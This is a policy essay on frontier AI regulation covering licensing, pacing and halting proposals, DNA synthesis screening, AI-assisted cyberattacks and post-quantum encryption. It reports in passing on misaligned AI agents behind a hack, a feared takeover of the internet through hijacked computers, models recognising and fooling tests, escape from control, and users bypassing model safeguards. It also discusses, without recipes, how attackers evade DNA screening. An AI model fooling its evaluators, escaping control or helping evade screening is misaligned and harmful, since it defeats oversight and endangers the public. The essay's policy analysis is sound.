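Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the agency can review only ten. If the law forbids release until the agency decides, ten models will be waiting after one year, and a newly submitted model will wait another year for its review. The licensing law will then work as a partial moratorium, even though legislators never voted for one. If the law instead approves models automatically when the agency misses a deadline, half of them will be released without a review.

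Under FRONTIER, developers do not have to wait for approval, but the emergency orders expire. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Commerce Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding of danger. If officials miss either deadline, the developer may go ahead even if it has not fixed the problem.

The best reply is that there are very few models to review. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Fees from these developers could also fund a large testing staff. A law could reduce the effect of delay by letting vetted users, such as the security teams that had early access to Mythos, work with a model during the review.

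### Models that never leave the company

Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack unless the rule had also covered testing. About a month after the FRONTIER bill appeared, one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, asked for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

Anthropic's proposal lists automated AI research as one of four dangers, but its proposed blocking power applies to deployment. A developer would use a model for such research inside the company, possibly long before selling it. If "deployment" means only release to customers, the government could learn about the danger but could not use this power to stop it.

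The EU's AI Act is unclear about whether its duties apply before a model goes on the market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, but its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, state that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

FRONTIER and SAFE address internal use more directly. FRONTIER's July version lets the Commerce Secretary suspend internal use and even development, and requires large developers to report catastrophic risks from models that only their staff use. SAFE would send in government evaluators before internal deployment. Legislators would still have to define when internal deployment begins, because developers learn what a model can do partly by using it. A rule covering every experiment would stop ordinary research, but one covering only finished models could apply too late. Evaluators inside the company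 could at least see unfinished models. The law could also require a review before staff give a model access to the internet or let it run research unsupervised.

### Political abuse

A government that can block a company's main product can also use that power to punish the company or help its rivals. The export controls on Anthropic's models illustrate this concern, although the lawmakers who wrote to the Commerce Department were asking about its reasons and had not shown that those reasons were improper.

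Amodei wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and FRONTIER's July version is one example of how a law could provide it. The Commerce Secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

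That last provision would stop other agencies from using different laws to get around these safeguards. But it would also remove tools that officials might need if the Secretary refused to act. An official determined to punish a company could still give another reason, such as ordinary trade policy.

The safeguards are also one-sided. A developer can challenge an order against its model, but the bill's summary mentions no way for anyone else to challenge a decision to leave a dangerous model on the market. A president who wanted to help a favoured company, or to stay ahead of China, might ignore a verifier's warning, and a court would have no order to review. If the Secretary had to publish each warning, with sensitive details removed, and explain any decision not to act, Congress and the public could at least see when this had happened.

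## The case for slowing or halting development

Under most approval rules, a developer can build whatever it likes and needs approval only once the model is finished. People who want to slow or halt development think that is too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a stricter version of approval, in which a company must stop development until auditors accept its argument that a model is safe. Westover argues that thieves could steal a training method from a company that has never deployed anything dangerous, and that a company that waits for a dangerous model before slowing down may find that slowing down takes longer than it expected. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous, and Westover expects auditors under commercial pressure to approve such models anyway.

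Slowing development at a late stage matters most if AI speeds up AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement. Suppose successive generations of a model take eight, four, two and one months to build, with the time continuing to halve. An agency that needs three months for a review could finish reviewing the first model before the second arrived. By the time it finished reviewing the third, the developer would have built the fourth, fifth and sixth.

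### What pacing means

Pacing limits how fast capabilities grow, while a halt stops development, at least above some level of capability. Daniel Eth, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to refusing to attach a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is more cautious than either. Because companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, it asks only for an international effort to develop the tools, so someone could sign it without wanting a slowdown today.

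Anton Leicht prefers pacing to a pause, which he thinks could leave whoever paused worse off when development resumed. But in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) he complains that no one knows what pacing would involve. Opponents can therefore attack measures that its supporters don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

### Amodei's plan

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical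 capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

He gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face hack, which alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

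Under his plan, companies would first accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States would keep its export controls on China in the meantime.

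His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns this into an outline for legislation. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, which goes beyond the power over deployment that Anthropic proposed in June. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

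That wait would probably delay AI progress by less than a year. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that it would delay superintelligence by about four months. The total delay can exceed 60 days because the wait applies to each successive model, but it is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The two estimates are not independent, since both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

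### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also slowed down on its own, postponing the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's parameters. No incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

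Lifland calculates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, and its staff can use the time to improve the methods they will apply when training starts.

Competition further limits the benefit of one company's delay, because the danger arrives as soon as any company reaches the dangerous capability. Suppose three companies would reach it on March 1, March 15 and April 1. If the first company delays by six weeks, the world gains only two weeks, because the second still gets there on March 15. If the second or third company delays instead, the world gains no time, though a company's restraint can still make its own model safer.

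Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Lifland thinks that, if the company kept it up, this would do more than the pretraining delay, pushing back the two milestones by about two and four weeks. He also values the practice it gives. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude might lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical capability level, so the waits would total 84 days. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, when the only safe course is to stop.

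### Four ways to pace a whole industry

Rules for every company would remove the problem of rivals overtaking a careful one, at least within one country. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options:

1. A temporary pause. Companies would use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training.
2. Minimum shares. At least 70% of a company's computing power would serve customers, and at least 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities.
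3. Older models for research. Companies could use AI in their own AI research only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. A ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. The government would set a limit.

Much research improves both safety and capabilities, so under the second option a regulator could hardly tell which a company was pursuing. Requiring companies to publish their results is meant to solve this problem. A company would pay the full cost of any advance in capabilities but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. But companies may then keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

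The risk ceiling shows how bad the AI Futures Project thinks the situation may be. In its example, each company may run a risk of roughly 1% per month, so three companies at that limit for 17 months would run a combined risk of about 40%. The project presents this as an improvement on the 75% risk it assumes for development at full speed. By comparison, the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft is one in a billion per flight hour.

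Rules based on a good risk assessment would slow companies only where slowing makes them safer. Limits on computing power are cruder, and most of the delay they produce comes early, when models are weaker and extra time is less useful. But an auditor can count chips more reliably than anyone can estimate the risk of extinction, and a government could less easily punish one company with a percentage limit that applies to all of them.

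In August the project considered the risk ceiling the best long-term regime, but by November its researchers were recommending compute limits for the present. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They admit that the definition of capabilities research has many edge cases, and a company under the cap would have a strong incentive to exploit them.

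In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to these proposals. To enforce the draft's limits on capability growth, CAISI would need either a measure of capability that developers could not easily game or reliable information about how they use their chips.

### An international halt

Whether pacing is enough depends on how much time alignment research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would require slowing development for many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. His organisation's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040,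 according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The international agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would go further. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these main rules:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need monitoring.
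- Owners of chip clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities.
- Members would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- People could go on using today's safe AI applications.

Because the two governments don't trust each other, they would track chips from the factory onwards and check how data centres use them. This partly answers Koonin's objection that data centres look much alike. Inspectors who knew where the chips were and could examine their use would not have to recognise a dangerous training run from outside.

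The research ban is harder to enforce, but the limit on training would fail without it. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁴ in seven years. A small team could work on such methods without a large data centre, so governments would have to rely on informants, intelligence agencies and legal penalties.

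The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence without the risks that justified the halt. Because no instrument can measure when that is, some government or international body would have to judge the evidence, and countries that expected to gain from resuming might judge it differently.

A sudden collapse of the agreement could also be dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that countries might accumulate computing power they are not using to improve AI. If the agreement broke down, they could put all of it into AI development at once, and progress might be faster than if nobody had stopped. Under the project's international plan, countries would try to deter this by threatening to destroy one another's computing capacity.

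MIRI's researchers have described a less abrupt route, in which countries first build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop development, and halt later. This would make a halt quicker to arrange in an emergency, but it would not create the political will for one, which Scher and colleagues concede does not yet exist.

### Ball and Tegmark on banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the statement in a debate with Dean Ball, which the Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast as *Superintelligence*.

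Ball first questioned how superintelligence would be defined. He expects that by about 2030 there could be an AI system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up many sciences and is better than any of the debaters at coding and law. He thinks it could do this without posing the dangers Tegmark fears, yet it would be banned under many definitions of superintelligence. He suggested that in practice legislators would pick some future model in the GPT series and forbid it because it sounded frightening.

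Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. It could list unacceptable harms, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or escaping control, and make companies show independent experts that the risk is small enough. Regulators treat medicines this way, requiring trials that would reveal side effects instead of banning each possible birth defect by name. Ball pointed out that this is a licensing system, and that aviation regulators certify an aircraft's many parts and processes without asking for proof that it will never crash.

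Tegmark's answer deals with the problem of definition, but it makes his proposal much more like the FAA model that Amodei supports. The two still differ if no company can show that it would keep a superintelligent system under control, because Tegmark's licence would then amount to a ban.

Ball also argued that researchers cannot learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, he argued, only an officially approved group could do that work, and it would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong objection to a ban that exempts a government laboratory. MIRI's limits would also apply to governments, so no group would be approved to build superintelligence, although whoever controlled the inspections would still have great power.

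Ball also worried about the benefits the world would lose. If a one-year delay postponed medical advances that would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, about 6 million more people would die. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. When asked for his probability of doom, Ball said 0.01%, which is too low to justify the delay even if it removed all the risk. He later said he had made up the figure on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. For anyone who thinks the probability is several per cent, a delay that removed even a tenth of the risk would save far more lives than it lost.

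### Would China overtake?

Amodei rejects a halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese companies learn partly from American models and methods, so they would slow down too. If the US government saw that China was about to overtake, it could let American companies speed up again. Racing ahead may also give Chinese spies a better model to steal if a company's security is poor.

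*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. This advantage matters more as AI does more of the research, because more chips can then run more AI researchers. Even if China pooled all its computing power and five American companies split the US total equally, each company would have almost twice as much as China.

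These arguments make a pause of several months look tolerable, provided that export controls hold. They do not support a unilateral halt lasting many years, which is why Lifland and MIRI emphasize an agreement with China so strongly.

### What lighter rules could do about extinction

Until there is such an agreement, people who want a halt have to judge weaker laws. In June 2026, Michael Dickens, who wants an international ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, assessed several of these laws by how much they would reduce extinction risk.

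| Measure | How it could help | Dickens's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | They slow development abroad and ease the pressure to race | They do nothing about competition between US companies |
| A public body for safety standards | Companies can adopt good practices more easily, and later laws have an overseer ready | Its main value is as preparation for stronger rules |
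| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Officials see the danger, and a later law could tie a shutdown to the results | Models may recognise tests, and a very capable one could fool them |
| Published safety frameworks | Outsiders can press companies to improve them | Most leading companies publish one already and can drop it when it is inconvenient |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Officials know when a run is starting | Notice achieves little without a power to restrict the run |
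| Whistleblower protection | Employees can reveal dangerous conduct | The effect on extinction risk is probably small |
| Incident reports | Officials and the public learn about frightening events | There may be no incident before it is too late |
| Security against model theft | Rivals cannot catch up by copying, so a slowdown is easier to arrange | Rules strict enough to work would hardly count as light |

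Dickens concludes that weak rules are good and strong ones are much better. He considers export controls and whistleblower protection beneficial with almost no downside, and thinks mandatory testing has a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem. Because he measures only extinction risk, he gives little credit to a rule that might prevent an epidemic that kills a million people. Someone more worried about biological attacks than about AI takeover could accept every reservation in the table and still value testing and security much more than he does.

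He also argues that campaigners gave up little by supporting weak bills like SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither was competing with a stronger one. That is less clearly true in Congress in December 2026, where the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE proposals differ greatly in strength and need many of the same votes.

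## Whether biological and cyber attacks can be blocked outside the model

Supporters of narrow measures respond to all three bills in Congress with the same argument, that if defenders can stop the attacks themselves, it matters much less who builds a capable model or whether a government approves its release. Stout would aim policy at the point where misuse happens. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to test this approach for engineered pathogens, computer break-ins and encryption.

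### Attackers who go around a measure

A measure can fail because it misses an attack or because the attacker avoids it. Let q be the share of attempts it stops among those it sees, and b the share of attackers who go around it. Everyone who goes around gets through, and so does a share 1 − q of the rest:

remaining risk = b + (1 − b)(1 − q)

Suppose DNA screening stops 95% of the dangerous orders that reach it, but 20% of attackers find a supplier that does not screen. The remaining risk is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24, so screening cuts the risk by only 76%. Perfect screening software would lower the remaining risk only to 0.20, while halving the share of attackers who avoid screening would lower it to 0.145.

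In biology, b depends mainly on suppliers that no rule covers. For limits on access to AI models, it depends on open-weight models, which people can run without anyone checking who they are. In both cases b can be much larger than the gap in coverage, because attackers look for gaps. If one supplier in five does not screen and attackers choose at random, b is 0.20. If they all know which supplier it is, b is close to 1 and screening at the other four stops almost none of them.

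### How DNA screening works

Ball doubts most arguments that AI could wipe out humanity, but he makes an exception for biology. In the comments on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he admitted to Representative Don Beyer that humans are vulnerable to biological threats. He saw this as one more reason for the strong biosecurity protections he already supported.

Someone planning an epidemic has to choose a pathogen, obtain it or the genetic material to build it, produce a living organism and release it. Screening targets the second step, where the attacker usually needs to buy something. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, compares DNA with more than 200 other points where a government might intervene and finds none that looked as promising. Unlike an order for pipettes, a DNA order shows what the buyer wants to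 make as well as who they are.

Suppliers compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. Screening software checks both the DNA and the protein it would produce, and flags close matches for review. Suppliers also check that the customer and institution are genuine and that the stated purpose is plausible.

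The software is cheap or free. Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look up their publications, employers and any sanctions against them. IFP cites a study in which this check cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the cheaper check would add little to the price.

### Twenty years to a binding rule

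In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended limiting federal research money to buyers who use nucleic acid suppliers that screen orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 but did not tie screening to federal funding until it released a framework in 2024. The framework only required suppliers to declare that they complied, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

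The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main rules. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

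The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers the whole market.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | What NTI wants in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Recipients of federal research money | Recipients of federal life-science money | Every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines |
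| Who checks the screening | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST verifies software and tests suppliers | NIST, including tests with AI-designed sequences |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | New machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised | The same screening and customer checks as other suppliers |

An attacker with private money can still buy from a supplier that serves only private customers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays other objections that specialists shared with the journal *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, since the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about customers who split their purchases among several suppliers, none of which sees the whole order. Drew Endy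 of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part.

The long delay weakens one argument for narrow measures, that governments can adopt them quickly because they burden few people. Screening had wide support, including from large suppliers that were losing business to competitors that skipped it. A rule with independent checks still took 20 years, and it covers only part of the market.

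### How well screening detects dangerous orders

DNA suppliers have done badly in tests of how they screen orders. Epstein and colleagues recount a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies supplied the DNA that the testers ordered, though the industry's consortium objected to the test. IFP acknowledges that specialists hotly debated the method of one published study, but IFP's authors have worked on or reviewed three unpublished studies that also found screening inadequate. They also had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

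These tests measure what suppliers do, which may be worse than what good software can do. The best-known test of the software appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2025. A team led by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, used AI to design about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through screening programs. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the programs caught nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Their makers then patched the programs, which still missed about 3%.

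Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* recounts that the team worked on the problem for ten months before publishing and sent the patch to DNA companies around the world. This is a good example of a narrow defence improving in response to AI, but it depended on friendly researchers finding the weakness first and on companies installing the patch.

The 3% figure is hard to turn into an estimate of risk because the team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in the laboratory with harmless proteins. They concluded that AI design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. But a determined attacker might choose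 designs more carefully than a researcher who generates thousands at once.

In July 2026 much of the same team tested four patched programs on shorter pieces of the AI-designed sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two worked well down to the shortest pieces the new federal policy covers. Newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. But all four look for resemblance to known threats, so they will fail if AI learns to design working proteins that resemble nothing in the databases. Software that instead predicts what a sequence does is not ready for everyday use.

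Forecasts of how long DNA synthesis screening will remain effective are getting shorter. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that screening may keep dangerous pathogens out of most people's reach for many years, though better protein design will gradually weaken it. IFP's June 2026 strategy did not treat AI-enabled evasion as the most pressing problem. Five months later, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) reported for Sentinel Bio that AI agents may make many screening procedures inadequate unless suppliers update them. New laboratory methods also mean that screening whole genes is no longer enough by itself. Monrad and colleagues remain optimistic about fixes, but say they would move away from screening if it stopped working.

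No one has measured q against real attackers. There is no known case of a bioweapon built with synthetic DNA, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to make malicious proteins. The evidence shows that good software catches most test orders, but many companies either do not use it or do not act on its results.

### Why partial coverage buys little

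At present, then, wider coverage would probably help more than better software. IFP and the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande modelled an attacker who can search for a supplier that does not screen and try again after a refusal. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers made almost no difference. The benefit grew quickly once coverage passed 50–60%, and IFP set 80% as its target.

To see why with a simpler example, suppose an attacker tries three suppliers at random, each supplier that screens orders catches 95% of dangerous ones, and nobody reports the failed attempts. If 10% of suppliers screen orders, the attacker succeeds 99.9% of the time, and if 20% do, 99.3%. Raising the share from 80% to 90% lowers the chance of success from 56% to 37%. Reporting failed attempts to the police would lower it further by stopping the attacker from trying again.

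IFP's target also depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that police used to trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars had it. For the same reason, IFP opposes public lists of suppliers that screen.

The new federal policy may show attackers which suppliers to try first. Researchers with federal grants must be able to find out which suppliers have a certificate, and an attacker who sees the same information will know which don't, though some of those may screen orders anyway. A law covering every supplier would avoid the problem.

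S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would do much to achieve that. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes rules for all suppliers that sell to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests. Senator Cotton's office lists the manufacturers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter asking for a legal duty to screen. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bills. California legislators have proposed a state version, AB 1864, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that customers could easily get around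 a patchwork of state laws.

Foreign suppliers are a harder problem. Of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, IFP places 25% in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the European Union. Even if all three required screening, their rules would cover only about 70% of suppliers. The EU's proposed Biotech Act includes screening rules, New Zealand has introduced legislation, and the UK has made mandatory screening a priority.

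Access to American customers may persuade some foreign suppliers to screen their orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty. IFP describes a German supplier that bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. Suppliers that don't sell to America would not have this incentive.

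### Routes that do not need synthetic DNA

Attackers can also start from a living pathogen. IFP considers live pathogens about as important to control as synthetic DNA, because modifying an existing organism is much easier than building one from nothing. Gronvall similarly points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it. Sentinel Bio has begun a programme on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and stocks of live pathogens. Staff there might notice misuse that a DNA supplier would never see.

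Laboratory skill is another barrier, and AI may be lowering it. In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, 153 people with no biology training spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025. Those with access did not do much better on the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, though they did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. IFP's authors would bet that no later trial will find so little effect. If they are right, more people will get as far as placing an order, and more of them will get past screening even if the screening stays the same.

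American law does little about the AI tools themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the November policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of biological design software. A separate policy from July restricts some dangerous experiments but generally permits purely computational work. Under this approach, which the first camp recommends, a failure at the supplier may have no legal backstop earlier in the chain.

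### Early access for defenders

A digital attack has no equivalent of the DNA supplier. An intruder uses a software flaw or a stolen password to get into a network, extends their access and then steals, locks or destroys something. Software makers can fix flaws, and organisations that use the software can install the fixes, require a second proof of identity at login and keep backups out of an intruder's reach. AI developers can also control who uses a model that is unusually good at hacking.

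In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei saw the model as evidence that frontier AI could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure. But the model also found thousands of flaws, which gave defenders a chance to fix them before attackers had a comparable tool.

How much defenders gained from their head start depends on how fast they fixed the flaws they found. Suppose they have six months before attackers get a similar model. If a software maker takes two months to write a fix and 80% of its customers install it in the remaining four, a fifth of the systems are still vulnerable when the six months end. Attackers can scan for those systems, using the published fix to help work out what to look for. Hospitals and factories often have machines that they cannot easily update or switch off, so some of the most important targets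 may be among the last to be fixed.

Restricting access also works only while the developer maintains the restriction and rivals do not release something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, but this pause does not bind any other company.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

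On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

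This is the best evidence in the debate that defenders can stop AI-assisted attacks without controlling AI. The known defences still worked where people used them, but many organisations did not use them, even though security agencies had recommended them for years. In the formula, q was high, and so was the share of attackers who could find an unprotected target.

Breaches still rose. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count alone does not show how many. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according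 to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Cheaper attacks can cause more breaches even when defences are as good as before. If an organisation stops 99% of attempts and the number of attempts rises eightfold, it suffers eight times as many breaches. It would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts to bring breaches back to their original number.

The NCSC's finding also covers only attacks that the agency saw, most of which did far less damage than a catastrophe would, so it does not show that the same precautions would stop a well-funded group with a frontier model from shutting down a power grid. It still suggests that a government could get quick results by, for instance, requiring infrastructure operators to meet basic security standards and helping small ones pay for them. Such rules would place no requirements on AI developers but would affect many more organisations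 than a licensing law for a few frontier companies.

### Open-weight models

In the NCSC's account, attackers got around access limits by using illicitly resold AI or open-weight models. Better customer checks might stop some of the illicit resale, but they can't stop someone from running an open-weight model, because that person isn't anyone's customer. That person can often remove the model's safeguards as well.

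Access limits on a closed model therefore delay attackers roughly until an open-weight model can do the same things. Several Chinese developers release their models' parameters. If they stay four to eight months behind American developers, as the AI Futures Project estimates, defenders have less than a year after each advance in hacking ability. After that, almost every attacker can avoid the limit by using an open-weight model, and b for that measure approaches 1.

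Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around its biosecurity safeguards, including those meant to keep out users in certain regions. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm, but someone intending harm could have used the same gaps.

Access limits would come too late for most biological design tools. Only 3% had any safeguards in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. It also cites a study by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that rated 13 of these tools as high-risk, eight of which were open-source.

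An open-weight model weakens DNA screening less than it weakens limits on hacking tools. A hacker with a capable model and an internet connection may need nothing else, whereas someone who has designed a pathogen on a laptop still needs biological material and a laboratory. So if a dangerous model is freely available, screening matters more, and it still works as long as it covers most suppliers. Screening would weaken if AI agents became good at finding suppliers that do not screen, since that would raise b even if no supplier changed its behaviour.

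### Replacing encryption before it fails

Encryption is the clearest case of a government acting before a danger arrived. A large quantum computer could break much of the public-key encryption that protects bank transfers, software updates and private messages. An attacker would need to intercept the data, store it and later obtain a machine or mathematical method that can decrypt it. The remedy is to encrypt data using mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve quickly, which requires no action from AI developers or quantum laboratories.

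NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In 2022, the US government set a 2035 target for moving federal systems to the new methods.

Starting early matters because a new encryption standard can't protect data that someone has already copied. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to switch, and its records must stay secret for 20 years. A record it sends with the old encryption just before the switch must stay unreadable for another 20 years, so the old encryption has to hold for 30 years from the start of the project.

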